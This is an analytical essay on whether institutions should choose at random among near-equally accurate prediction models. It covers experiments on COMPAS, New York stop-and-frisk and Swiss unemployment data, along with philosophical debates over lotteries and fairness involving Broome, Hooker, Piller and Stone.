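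In the university example, the highest minimum that still cancels the gap is 0.25. The university would use the grades and references models with probability 0.25 each and the activities model with probability 0.5. Ana and Cara would each have a chance of 0.25, and Ben a chance of 0.5. The expected rate of wrongful refusal would rise from 35 to 37.5 per cent in both groups. An even draw would raise the minimum to one-third but leave a gap of almost 7 percentage points against rural applicants.

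These constraints protect people who are already in the records, but a later applicant might be admitted only by a discarded model. To cover newcomers, the developer could set a minimum probability for every model, though this minimum may have to be very low when there are many models. The person-by-person search trains one model for each training record, or about 2,640 for COMPAS. If all of them stayed within the margin, the minimum could be at most about 0.0004. Constraints on people can guarantee a higher chance of a favourable outcome, because a few models may together favour everyone in the region.

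In *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021) solve a related problem by finding a lottery over rankings that maximises the lowest expected benefit anyone receives. Every ranking in the lottery must meet a group requirement. In their example, the ranking of eight candidates must include enough women near the top. Under the best single ranking, one man falls two places below his position on merit. A lottery over four rankings reduces the worst expected loss to three-quarters of a place, the same for all four men.

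If this approach were applied to near-equal models, it would require group balance and then make the smallest individual chance as large as possible. Every ranking in García-Soriano and Bonchi's lottery meets the group requirement, whereas Ali and colleagues' method can mix models that are each unbalanced. García-Soriano and Bonchi also suggest publishing the whole distribution before the draw, so that people can check their chances. A university that did this would have to tell Cara in advance if she had no chance.

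### How the experiments worked

Ali and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first is the invented data with sparse clusters, which contain the two groups in different proportions. The second is the COMPAS data, which describe each of 5,287 defendants by seven features. The third is the New York stop-and-frisk data, which describe each of 5,832 pedestrians by 22 features and are used to predict whether the police found a weapon. In the last two, the groups are African-American and white people.

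They trained linear models on half of each dataset, used a quarter to select near-equal models and set the probabilities, and tested on the remaining quarter. They averaged the results over five random splits. The margin was 0.02 for the invented data and 0.01 for the others. They compared the draw with optimised probabilities against the single most accurate model, a conventional fair model that equalises error rates over everyone, and a draw in which all near-equal models have the same probability.

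The table shows the gaps in false positive rates when the person-by-person search defines the region. For the real data, the gap is the white rate minus the African-American rate. In the COMPAS data, a false positive is a wrong prediction that a defendant will reoffend. In the New York data, the positive label means that the police found no weapon, so a false positive is a wrong prediction that the person has no weapon.

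| Data and measure | Most accurate model | Conventional fair model | Even draw | Optimised draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: gap inside region | +0.30 | −0.06 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Invented: gap outside region | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Invented: overall gap | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Invented: accuracy | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| COMPAS: gap inside region | −0.11 | +0.34 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
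| COMPAS: gap outside region | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| COMPAS: overall gap | −0.19 | +0.02 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| COMPAS: accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| New York: gap inside region | −0.25 | +0.15 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| New York: gap outside region | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| New York: overall gap | −0.28 | +0.04 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| New York: accuracy | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

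### Results inside the region

Three datasets, two search methods and two error rates give twelve comparisons. Inside the region, the optimised draw had a smaller gap than the most accurate model in nine of them and an equal gap in the other three. It also had a smaller gap than the even draw in nine. The clearest improvements were on the invented data, where the false positive gap fell from 0.46 to zero, with no loss of accuracy, when the search for overall disagreement defined the region.

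Accuracy changes little because the expected accuracy of a randomly drawn model is the weighted average of the models' accuracies, and all of them are within a small margin of the best on the data used to select them. This margin does not hold exactly for new people. On the New York data, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.73, more than the margin of 0.01.

Results on the real data were mixed. On COMPAS, when the search for overall disagreement defined the region, the false positive gap was +0.08 for the most accurate model and −0.08 for the optimised draw, so the disadvantage moved to the other group but was no smaller. The false negative gap shrank from −0.20 to −0.02, but the even draw reduced it further, to −0.004. On New York, with the person-by-person search, a false positive gap of −0.18 remained inside the region. The conventional model, which did not specifically target the region, had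 a smaller gap of 0.15.

The New York gap may have remained because the near-equal models all had gaps in the same direction, or because probabilities that balanced the groups in the selection data did not balance them in the test data. The searches select models that disagree with the baseline, regardless of which group each model favours, so they may not find models whose gaps cancel. Dai and colleagues stress that developers need to search deliberately for fair models among equally accurate ones. The same advice would apply to finding models for a draw.

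Small differences in these results deserve little weight. The search for overall disagreement put 12 per cent of defendants in the region, which would be about 160 of the roughly 1,320 people in the test quarter of COMPAS. Dividing them by race and by whether they reoffended leaves an average of 40 people per cell, so a gap of 0.08 amounts to about three people. The published tables give averages over the five splits but not how much the splits varied. The method also balanced false positives and false negatives in separate runs, so an institution would have to choose one or solve a harder problem to balance both.

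### The gaps that remain outside the region

The draw cannot change any error outside the region, because all the near-equal models make the same prediction there. On COMPAS, with the person-by-person search, African-American defendants outside the region who did not reoffend were still 24 percentage points more likely than white ones to be wrongly predicted to reoffend. White defendants outside the region who did reoffend were 54 points more likely than African-American ones to be wrongly predicted not to. Over all defendants, the optimised draw reduced the false negative gap only from 0.33 to 0.26.

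When the search for overall disagreement defined the region, the overall gaps on COMPAS were slightly larger than the most accurate model's (−0.20 and 0.35, compared with −0.19 and 0.33). *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) summarises the 2021 work as showing that fixing unfairness only where models disagree "effectively eliminates biases". That matches the results inside the region on the invented data, but not the overall results for defendants or pedestrians.

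Ali and colleagues leave these gaps alone deliberately, because they regard the errors outside the region as noise. The real-data experiments do not test that assumption. They used linear models, partly because these are easier to explain, and Ali accepts that if an institution chooses simpler models for this reason, errors outside the region may be due to model uncertainty as well as noise. A richer model might then correct some of the mistakes that the draw leaves in place.

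The results for the conventional fair model partly support their criticism of existing methods. On COMPAS, when the search was for overall disagreement, the model nearly equalised overall error rates but had a false positive gap of 0.83 inside the region, to the disadvantage of white defendants. Much of the correction was made on a small group of people whose predictions were ambiguous. On the New York data, its gap outside the region was far smaller than the most accurate model's, so it had changed some predictions on which the near-equal models agreed. Its accuracy was also ten points lower.

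But on COMPAS the conventional model reduced the overall gaps to 0.02 and 0.03 while lowering accuracy by at most one point. A court that cared about error rates over all defendants would have good reason to prefer it. The comparison also makes conventional methods look less accurate, because Ali and colleagues trained 100 fair models for each dataset and selected the fairest for each split. A developer could have accepted a slightly larger gap for better accuracy. Zafar and colleagues, whose method of preparing the COMPAS and New York data Ali and colleagues followed, had found that avoiding unequal error rates often reduces accuracy only a little.

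### The untested claim about desirability

None of these experiments measures whether a random decision is more desirable to the people it affects. Ali and colleagues assert that it would be. In one New York result, their method was no fairer inside the region than the most accurate model, but they say the random decision is still preferable because the right outcome for these people is ambiguous.

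They did not ask defendants, pedestrians or anyone else to compare the two procedures. Ali's thesis includes an experiment with 643 participants, but it did not test random decisions. Participants estimated apartment prices and then reviewed their answers, in some cases with a computer's advice.

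## Whether a chance can satisfy a claim

The case for a random decision depends partly on what a chance is worth to someone who goes on to lose. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly using examples in which two people want a good they cannot share, such as a kidney for transplant.

### Diamond's example

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism, on which society should maximise people's total welfare, from a few assumptions about rational choice. One was that society should rank risky options by their expected value, as a rational individual does. Peter Diamond objected to this assumption in 1967, and Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* describes his objection as background to later work on lotteries.

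Suppose a university has one place left, and Ana and Ben would each gain one unit of welfare from it. Admitting Ana produces a total of 1, and so does admitting Ben. If the university holds a draw that Ana wins with probability p, the expected total is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1

for any value of p. On Harsanyi's assumption, an even draw is no better than simply giving Ana the place, or than a draw in which she has a 99 per cent chance. Diamond thought this conflicted with people's sense of fairness, which favours the even draw.

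Whichever procedure the university uses, only one of the two applicants gets a place. Anyone who prefers the even draw must therefore care about something besides the final distribution of welfare, though Diamond's example doesn't show what that is.

### Broome's theory of claims

The philosopher John Broome proposed an answer in 1984 and developed it in "Fairness" (1990). His argument has six steps:

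1. Some of the reasons for giving someone a good are duties to that person. Broome calls these reasons claims. They can arise from need, desert, rights or a debt of gratitude.
2. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims call for equal satisfaction, stronger claims for more, and weaker claims for less but not for nothing.
3. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, giving it to either of them is unfair to the other. Only giving it to nobody would be perfectly fair.
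4. There is also a reason to satisfy claims, separate from fairness. It usually outweighs the unfairness, so somebody should get the good.
5. Giving both people the same chance treats their claims equally to some extent, although the outcome is unequal. Broome describes this as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".
6. A draw is therefore fairer than giving the good directly to one of them, though less fair than withholding it.

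Fairness in this sense is always comparative. We can't tell whether Ben was treated fairly by looking at Ben alone, just as we can't tell whether two people are equally rich from one person's bank balance.

The argument does not require a draw in every case. Piller mentions two competing firms, each of which would rather a public resource went to neither of them than to its rival. Here the benefit may be too small to justify the unfair outcome. In other cases the benefit is so large that it outweighs the fairness of a draw. Broome (1998) argues in *Kamm on fairness* that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five without tossing it.

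Broome then extends the argument to claims that are slightly unequal. If two people are equally hungry and there is food for one, each should have an even chance. Broome finds it implausible that if one of them were very slightly less hungry, that person's fair chance should fall from one half to zero. Ideally, the chances should be proportional to the claims, which calls for a weighted lottery. He adds that if draws were fair only for exact ties, the smallest difference between claims would matter more than the fairness a draw provides, and fairness is too important for that. Piller accepts this argument but concedes that it won't persuade anyone who denies that a draw between unequal claims is fair.

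The extension would help defenders of random decisions, because exact ties between real applicants are rare. But two models can be equally accurate overall even when the people they disagree about have very different claims. In the invented records of twenty students, half of each mixed group did well, so Ana and Ben would have equal claims if claims depended on the likelihood of success. If instead 90 per cent of Ana's group and 10 per cent of Ben's had done well, the models would not have tied on those students, but the activities model might still have fallen within the margin if there were few such students.

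Broome offers no complete account of where claims come from, so it is also unclear whether likely success gives anyone a claim. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply his theory to decisions made with machine learning and count merit as a source of claims, alongside need and desert.

### What the loser has received

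Much of the criticism concerns the fifth step. In 1988 the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described a lottery as a way of dividing an indivisible good by probability. If there are G units for P people, each person receives a G/P chance of one unit. With 20 places for 40 applicants, everyone would have an equal share before the draw, in the form of a one-half chance of a place. On this view, Ben has received what he was due even if he loses.

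In "Let Them Eat Chances" (1996), the philosopher David Wasserman questioned whether a chance is itself a good to distribute. Henning develops this doubt through a series of cases in *From Choice to Chance?*. He accepts that people rightly prefer having a chance to having none, but denies that this makes a chance a benefit in its own right.

Suppose there is one can of food for several hungry people. If the organisers hand out can openers before deciding who gets the can, everyone should take one, because the winner will need it. The organisers could instead give the winner a can and an opener together. The losers would be no worse off, since an opener is useless without a can. Henning argues that something can be worth having within one kind of procedure without giving anyone a reason to prefer that procedure.

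In another case, a rescuer can save only one of two people, A and B. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. B has no idea whose name it is and thinks both equally likely. If survival is worth V to B, each procedure has an expected value of 0.5V. If the chance in the coin toss were an additional good, worth s, the toss would be worth 0.5V + s, and B should prefer it even to a slightly better prospect of being the person on the paper. Henning thinks this counts the same prospect twice. (B's odds with the paper reflect only B's ignorance, so a defender of lotteries can't easily say that the paper provides the same good.)

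The university's choice is similar. If Ben thinks the university is equally likely to adopt the grades model or the activities model, he expects the same from that decision as from an even draw, so he has no self-interested reason to ask for the draw, although he may have a moral one.

Henning also argues that B's chance of rescue is no longer a benefit to B once B has lost the toss. Suppose the authorities then offer to cancel the result and hold a new lottery in which B has a much lower chance. B should accept, however low the new chance is. Yet cancelling the toss would mean that B never really had the original 50 per cent chance, because a chance of rescue is real only if the result is binding. If B still possessed that chance as a benefit, B would be giving something up by accepting, but it seems clear that B would lose nothing.

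Piller replies that Henning and several others have misread Broome. Piller takes "surrogate satisfaction" to mean that a lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness. Kornhauser and Sager's account suggests a different reading, in which a chance is a substitute for the good. On Piller's reading, a lottery with equal chances treats people equally in one way, even though its unequal outcome treats them unequally in another. It can therefore be partly fair even if the loser receives nothing valuable.

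This is the better version of the theory. Broome's critics had some excuse, though, because he wrote that a lottery helps only if a chance counts as surrogate satisfaction of the person's claim. Piller's reading also has to explain why equal chances matter more than trivial forms of equal treatment, such as a university printing all its applicants' letters on the same paper. The most natural answer is that the chances determine who gets the place, but Henning could accept that and still ask why the university must use chances to decide.

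If Piller is right, fairness depends on how people's chances compare with their claims, and Ali and colleagues are wrong to emphasise how many people have some chance. In the example with three models, one solution gave Ana a chance of 0.4, Ben 0.6 and Cara zero. If all three have equal claims, that draw is unfair before anyone knows the result, and Cara gains nothing from the other two having a chance. Giving Cara a tiny chance would make the claim about "most people" more accurate but would hardly make the draw fairer.

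Balancing error rates between groups doesn't solve this problem. Castro points out in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* that a group's error rate is not each member's chance of suffering an error.

### Keeping bad reasons out

The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries without assuming that a chance is worth anything. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, he says that all arguments about drawing lots come down to a "sanitizing effect", meaning that a lottery lets people decide without using reasons, good or bad. An admissions officer who tosses a coin between Ana and Ben can't favour Ana because of her accent or Ben because his father is a donor. If Ben loses, he gets no place, but he can be confident that the officer did not reject him out of prejudice.

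A coin toss shuts out good reasons as well. If Ben has the stronger claim, he will still lose half the time, because the university has excluded a relevant consideration along with the irrelevant ones. That may sometimes be a sensible precaution against a corrupt official. But as an account of what justice requires, Stone's argument supports a draw only when no good reasons remain for choosing one person over another. Piller reports that Stone himself thinks the person with the stronger claim should get the good.

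Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, defend a similar order for health care. They would include any factor that matters among the main criteria from the start, and settle any remaining ties by lottery. A university following this advice would decide how much group balance mattered before it declared a tie. Ali and colleagues instead build group balance into the probabilities of the draw, so their lottery is not free of reasons in Stone's sense.

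Stone's argument also gives little support for a separate draw for each applicant. Once the university has committed to a model, an official who follows it cannot favour Ana. Someone could favour her earlier, when choosing the model, but drawing one model by lot for the whole intake would prevent that just as well as separate draws would.

Keeping bad reasons out of a decision does not guarantee equal chances either. *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (Stone 2009) sets three conditions for a just lottery, which are efficient outcomes, fair outcomes and fair treatment, and fair treatment depends on the allocator's intentions. If an officer assigns Ana heads and Ben tails without knowing that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the officer's intentions are faultless, but Ben's chance is only 40 per cent. Castro similarly argues that a lottery can be fair even if its result was determined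 in advance, provided that nobody loses because of something irrelevant, such as having no friends at the hospital that is allocating a kidney. By that standard, a fixed model might also be fair to Ben if nobody chose it to favour people like Ana and it relied on nothing irrelevant.

Even an impartial draw leaves one person without the good. A review of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* objects that the loser is disadvantaged by brute luck. Broome's theory accounts for this complaint better than Stone's does. On Broome's view, the loser still had a claim equal to the winner's, so some unfairness remains even if the officer did everything right.

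### When one claim is much stronger

Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, makes the best-known objection to weighted lotteries. Suppose one person needs an indivisible dose of medicine to survive and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, a proportional lottery would give the second person roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the dose. Hooker thinks it would be wrong to take even that risk with the first person's life, and that giving the medicine to the dying person is completely fair. He says the same about a good that one person deserves four times as much as another, because an 80–20 lottery would sometimes reward the less deserving person for no good reason.

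Hooker also rejects Broome's argument that Broome's theory explains better than any rival why lotteries are sometimes fair. One of Broome's examples is a mission that will probably kill whoever goes on it. Someone has to go, and one candidate would do the job better than the rest but is no more likely to survive. Broome thinks all the candidates have an equal claim to be left behind, so fairness favours an equal draw, even if the mission's importance outweighs fairness. Hooker accepts there is a case for a draw, but he explains it by a simpler principle, that people with equal claims should have equal chances if an equal division is impossible or its disadvantages are too great. This principle does not lead to weighted lotteries.

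Hooker does accept proportional shares for some divisible goods. If Joe has promised Jack £400 and Jill £800 but has only £600, he should pay Jack £200 and Jill £400. But nobody divides a job among the candidates according to merit. Hooker concludes that proportion is appropriate for some goods and agreements, and that Broome was wrong to treat it as the whole of fairness.

Piller thinks the medicine example is misleading because the benefits differ so much that we have a strong reason apart from fairness to save the life. He prefers a case in which two people have finished a shared task early and only one can go home. Piller agrees with Hooker that if one of them did nine-tenths of the work, that person should simply go. But he thinks a draw is fairer if the split was 51 to 49.

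Piller argues that Broome's theory allows both answers, because a weighted lottery is fair in giving people chances in proportion to their claims but unfair in risking that the weaker claim is satisfied. In the 51–49 case, refusing to hold a draw denies a 49 per cent chance to someone whose claim is almost as good. In the 90–10 case, refusing denies someone only a 10 per cent chance, while the draw might send home the person who did a tenth of the work. He leaves the question of which unfairness is worse to moral judgement.

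A simple formula, which is not Piller's, shows what the judgement involves. Let w be the weaker claimant's proportional chance, so that 1 − w is the stronger claimant's. Refusing to hold a draw costs the weaker claimant a chance of w. Holding it creates a probability w that the weaker claim wins, in which case the outcome is worse by the difference between the claims, 1 − 2w. If unfairness in outcomes counts k times as much as unfairness in chances, it is fairer to skip the draw when

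k · w(1 − 2w) > w, or k(1 − 2w) > 1.

If k is 1, this is never true, so a weighted draw would always be fairer, even in the case of the life and the finger. If k is 2, it is true whenever w is below 0.25. Piller's answers to his two cases are both right for any k between 1.25 and 50, so a person can accept both without a precise view about k, but must think that outcomes matter somewhat more than chances.

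This makes Hooker's objection less damaging to Broome, whose own examples mostly involve small differences between claims. But the objection still applies when one applicant's claim is far stronger than another's. A draw between them for the last place is then probably unfair, even if models that are nearly equally good disagree about both applicants.

### Weighted draws, equal draws and ties

Philosophers disagree about whether to hold a weighted draw, hold an equal draw, or give the good to the stronger claimant when claims differ slightly. Broome considers a weighted draw ideal, but allows that an equal draw may be fairer than none. Under Hooker's principle, the stronger claimant gets the good however small the difference. Piller finds that implausible, and it seems odd that working one minute longer could turn a claimant's even chance into a certainty.

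Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, considers lotteries as a way of resolving ties, and criticises Broome for treating fairness as purely a matter of relative satisfaction. A different position gives strict priority to fair outcomes, so that the fairness of a lottery matters only in choosing between equally fair outcomes. This view allows an equal draw between equal claims, but not a weighted draw between unequal claims, because satisfying the stronger claim is already the fairer outcome.

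Successive draws raise a further problem. Piller criticises the philosopher Gerard Vong for describing the chance, on Broome's theory, as a surrogate for the benefit itself. If a chance satisfied Ben's claim, he would have no claim left after losing. If another place became free the next day, the university could then limit the second draw to people who had not yet had a chance. That seems wrong, since Ben still has no place. Jain, Creel and Wilson say that, on Broome's view, someone who goes without a kidney still has a claim after the allocation. This is easier to understand if the first draw treated Ben fairly to a degree without satisfying his claim.

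People who hold these positions agree much more about exact ties than about anything else. Even Hooker thinks that equal claims to an indivisible good call for equal chances. Henning, the exception, accepts that a lottery can be a convenient way to decide and can relieve people of a painful choice, but he sees no convincing argument that anyone has a duty to hold one.

### Measuring the strength of claims

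The philosophers Kirkpatrick and Eastwood objected in 2015 that the weights for a weighted lottery are almost impossible to calculate. It is hard to say, for example, how much stronger a claim to keep an arm is than a claim to keep a finger. As Piller presents their argument, a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair, so a theory that requires the right weights sets a standard we can rarely meet.

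If one person has worked nine hours on a task and another has worked one, their contributions are clearly in a ratio of nine to one. In harder cases, Piller suggests that there may be no exact ratio, only a range. He would put the chance for the claim to the arm between about 75 and 98 per cent. An institution could pick a number from the range at random and use it as the weight.

Under that suggestion, the institution still has to choose a precise chance. If every number in the range is equally likely, the person who might lose an arm has an overall chance of 86.5 per cent, exactly as in a single lottery with that weight. A different way of picking from the range would give a different figure. Piller could fairly reply that any choice within the range is reasonable.

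Jain, Creel and Wilson reply that the same difficulty affects every way of allocating resources, including methods based on utility or rights. This is true, but a weighted lottery needs more information than some of the alternatives. A university needs to know only the order of the claims to give a place to the strongest claimant, but it must know how far apart they are to set proportional chances. For an equal draw, it needs to know only who is roughly tied. Broome said that he didn't mean "proportion" too precisely, and the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the objection leaves Broome's account of fairness untouched. Difficulty in measuring claims seems to be more a reason for caution about the weights than for rejecting the theory.

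Kirkpatrick and Eastwood also accuse Broome of undermining his own theory, because he criticises decisions by experts but would need experts to measure claims. Piller answers that Broome only warned that experts may be biased. Broome's main point was that an expert who understood fairness would hold a lottery too. On his theory, lotteries treat claims proportionally, so a university that knew for certain that Ana and Ben had equal claims would have the same reason to hold one as a university that was unsure. His theory therefore does not by itself make model uncertainty a reason for a lottery.

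### When the applicant has no rival

In all these examples, satisfying one person's claim means leaving another's unsatisfied. But an ambiguous loan applicant may not be competing with anyone. If a bank can afford to lend to both Ana and Ben, it can treat them equally by lending to both or to neither. These options are equally fair under Broome's theory, and the separate reason to satisfy claims favours lending to both. A draw that gives only one of them a loan would create an avoidable inequality.

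Hooker's view leads to the same result for a different reason. He imagines owing £50 each to Jack and Jill and burning the money that could have repaid them. On Broome's theory this is fair, because both get nothing. Hooker thinks it is unfair to both, since fairness requires the greatest possible proportional satisfaction of claims. If the debtor instead had £100, tossed a coin and paid only the winner, the loser would have had an even chance of payment, but on either theory the debtor should have paid them both.

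The comparison assumes that the applicants have claims, which is doubtful for loans. Piller notes that someone who needs an onion has a claim against very few people, perhaps a neighbour they have helped before. A bank may owe applicants an honest assessment without owing any of them credit. Jain, Creel and Wilson say that even the best candidate has no claim to work at a company with no openings, but gains one when a job opens. Their formal argument concerns scarce goods, with far fewer places than people, so it does not cover a lender with enough money for everyone.

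A bank could answer that its capacity to take risks is limited even if its funds are not. Suppose it gains one unit from a loan that is repaid and loses four from a default, and 100 ambiguous applicants each have an even chance of repaying. The expected loss on each loan is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1, or 1.5 units. If the bank sets aside 30 units for such losses, it can make 20 loans. If the 100 applicants have equal claims to these loans, Broome's argument supports a lottery that gives each of them a 20 per cent chance. But the bank must first decide to set the money aside, and Broome's argument gives it no reason to do so.

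Release before trial is different again, because the competing interest is public safety. A court might see a draw as a compromise between the defendant's claim to freedom and other people's claim to protection. Hooker discusses a similar conflict over medical treatment, in which fairness favours one patient and total benefit favours the other. He says that someone who can't decide which matters more might toss a coin, but that fairness would not demand it. A draw is even harder to justify if the defendant has a right to be free unless the court shows good grounds for detention. Such rights are not to be honoured in proportion, and a defendant who loses the draw could object that the court detained them without good grounds.

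Stone's argument does not depend on competition, since good reasons may not settle even a decision about a single applicant. But a bank can keep bad reasons out by applying one rule to everybody in the ambiguous region, such as lending to them all. It needs a lottery only if it wants to approve some of these people and refuse others. If the bank insists on following one model or the other, so that either Ana or Ben will be refused, an even draw gives them equal chances, but they could reasonably ask why the bank limited itself to those options.

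Piller's example of a teacher who marks essays by rolling dice fits the applicant without a rival rather well. Every student has the same chance of a good mark, and one student's mark doesn't lower another's. Piller says the students can call this unjust, even if it treats them all alike, because the teacher owed them a proper assessment of their work. A bank that chooses between models at random has at least read the application, and it can say that its models disagree. The refused applicant may still ask why that disagreement should count against a loan the bank could have made.

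## Setting the size of each person's chance

When places are scarce and several applicants have some claim to them, the institution needs a rule for setting each person's chance. In their 2024 paper on scarce resources, Jain and colleagues turn Broome's theory of claims into a procedure for doing this. Other rules base the chance on the probability that a person is among the best candidates, or on the balance between groups, and can give the same person a very different chance.

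### Drawing in rounds

The procedure fills the places one at a time. In each round, the institution gives every remaining person a weight, which is that person's probability of winning the round. Jain and colleagues call the allocation fair in Broome's sense if the weights meet two conditions in every round:

- A person with a stronger claim has a greater weight than a person with a weaker one.
- Everyone with a claim above zero has a weight above zero.

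Picking only the people with the strongest claims breaks both conditions, because it gives everyone else a weight of zero, however strong their claims are. Giving everyone an equal chance breaks the first condition when their claims differ in strength.

These conditions are looser than Broome's theory. They restrict the order of the weights but not their size, so three people with claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could have weights of 0.34, 0.335 and 0.325, or of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. As written, they do not even require equal weights for equal claims. The lottery that Jain and colleagues give as their main example is stricter. It divides each person's claim by the total of the claims still in the draw:

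weight of person i in round t = cᵢ / Cₜ

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and compete for two places. Ana wins the first round with probability 0.6. If Ben wins it instead, her weight in the second round is 0.6/0.7, and if Cara wins it, 0.6/0.9. Her overall chance is therefore

0.6 + 0.3 × (0.6/0.7) + 0.1 × (0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.92.

| Person | Claim | Final chance of a place |
|---|---|---|
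| Ana | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Cara | 0.1 | 0.29 |

Ana's claim is six times as strong as Cara's, but her chance is only about three times as large. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, since strictly proportional chances would be 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and nobody can have a chance above 1. But drawing in rounds brings the chances closer together even when strict proportion is possible, because the others face weaker competition once the strongest claimant has won a place and left the draw. With claims of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, proportional chances would be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, whereas two rounds give about 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55.

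An institution that wants exact chances can fix them first and then make a single draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, suggest doing this with systematic sampling, an old statistical method. To give Ana, Ben and Cara chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 of getting one of two places, the institution marks out a line of length 2, on which Ana has the stretch from 0 to 0.8, Ben from 0.8 to 1.5 and Cara from 1.5 to 2. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and gives the places to the people whose stretches contain u and u + 1. If u is 0.3, Ana and Ben win, and if u is 0.6, Ana and Cara do.

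### Leaving some people out of the draw

A fully proportional lottery is open to Hooker's objection that a very weak claim might beat a very strong one. Jain and colleagues give the example of two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99 per cent chance of surviving and the other with 1 per cent. They respond with a partial lottery, in which the institution gives some places outright to the strongest claimants and fills the remaining places by weighted draw among the people closest to the cut-off. A university with 20 places might admit the top ten applicants and draw the other ten from the next 20.

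They simulated this split, with half the places filled by lottery, for 1,000 people whose claims matched their probability of being useful to the institution. Compared with taking the strongest claimants, it lowered the expected share of useful selections by less than 5 percentage points at every selection rate shown.

The partial lottery does bring back a problem that Broome wanted to avoid. The applicant ranked 30th has a chance and the one ranked 31st has none, even if their claims are almost the same. Goldberg and colleagues remove this jump by letting the chance rise in a straight line with a person's score s:

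p = w · s + b, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

The institution chooses the slope w and then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of places. For example, if there are two places, the slope is 2 and the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, then b is −0.6 and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A small change in one score now makes only a small change in anyone's chance. A flatter slope makes the chances more stable and brings more people into the draw, but high scorers miss out more often.

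This method is meant to limit the effect of small errors in the scores, whatever the scores measure. It also assumes that a gap of 0.1 means the same all along the scale. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* avoids that assumption by using only a range of possible quality for each candidate. If two ranges overlap, either candidate might be better. The institution sets the chances to maximise the number of truly top candidates it can expect to select under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow. A candidate whose whole range lies above another's never loses out to that person. The draw in rounds does not guarantee this, and Ana would lose to both Ben and Cara about 8 per cent of the time.

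But planning for the worst case can lower a person's chance when more places become available. Suppose there is one place and either of two candidates might be the best, so each has a chance of one half. Then a second place is added. The first candidate is now certain to belong in the top two, but the second candidate and two others are all possible for the remaining place. Each of those three gets a chance of one third, so the second candidate's chance has fallen from one half. Under the straight-line rule, an extra place never lowers anyone's chance.

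### When claims have to be predicted

Institutions usually have to estimate people's claims with a model. They could weight each person's chance by the model's predictions, but the model may be much less accurate about some people than others, so a person with a stronger claim could get a smaller chance. Jain and colleagues therefore propose two lotteries that account for uncertainty. In MIT News' *Study* (2024), Wilson gives the example of two kidney patients whose projected lifespans differ by only five years, a difference that is hard to measure. She thinks decisions should include more randomness when they are less certain.

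One proposal uses agreement between models. The developer retrains the model on random samples of the records, and each version picks its top candidates for the available places. Anyone whom every version picks gets a place outright. Anyone whom only some versions pick enters a weighted draw in rounds, with a weight based on the share of versions that picked them. (The pseudocode in the appendix uses the predicted claims as weights instead, so it is unclear which version produced the published results.)

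This would have helped Cara in the earlier example of the three admissions models, where balancing error rates left her with no chance. If there is one place and the grades, activities and references models would each give it to a different applicant, then Ana, Ben and Cara each have a one in three chance of getting it. How the models treat other groups of applicants doesn't affect these chances.

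However, the agreement lottery does not meet the second condition, because a person with a positive claim gets no chance if no version picks them. Whether any version picks them may also depend on luck, because Jain and colleagues train only 11 versions. If a person would be among the top candidates in 2 per cent of possible versions, there is an 80 per cent probability that none of the 11 picks them.

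The other proposal concerns outliers, people who are unlike those in the training data. The developer measures each person's average distance from the training records and flags those who are further away than most people in a separate set of records. The institution then holds a lottery among everyone flagged, with equal chances, for any places the model would have given to flagged people, though here too the pseudocode uses a weighted draw. People who are not flagged keep the places the model gives them.

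### The Swiss unemployment experiment

Jain and colleagues tested these designs on Swiss records from 2003. They used the records of the 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance, which show how long each person stayed out of work without it. They assumed that people who would otherwise be unemployed for at least a year had the strongest claim to help. About 44 per cent of the sample were in this group.

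The researchers trained three kinds of model on 80 per cent of the records and tested them on the rest, with places for a quarter of the people. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, a decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and a random forest combines many trees. Utility was the share of places that went to people who remained unemployed for a year. Picking people at random would score about 44 per cent. For a fair comparison, the draw near the cut-off covered the same numbers of places and people as the agreement lottery.

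| Model | Places drawn by lot | People in the draw | Utility with no draw | Utility with agreement lottery | Utility with draw near cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, the agreement lottery lowered the share of places going to long-term unemployed people by 0.2 percentage points, and the draw near the cut-off lowered it by 0.6. Each test had about 3,900 places, so roughly 8 fewer long-term unemployed people would have received help under the agreement lottery and 23 fewer under the draw near the cut-off. Both losses are small compared with the model's 20-point advantage over random selection, even though the institution drew almost a third of the places by lot.

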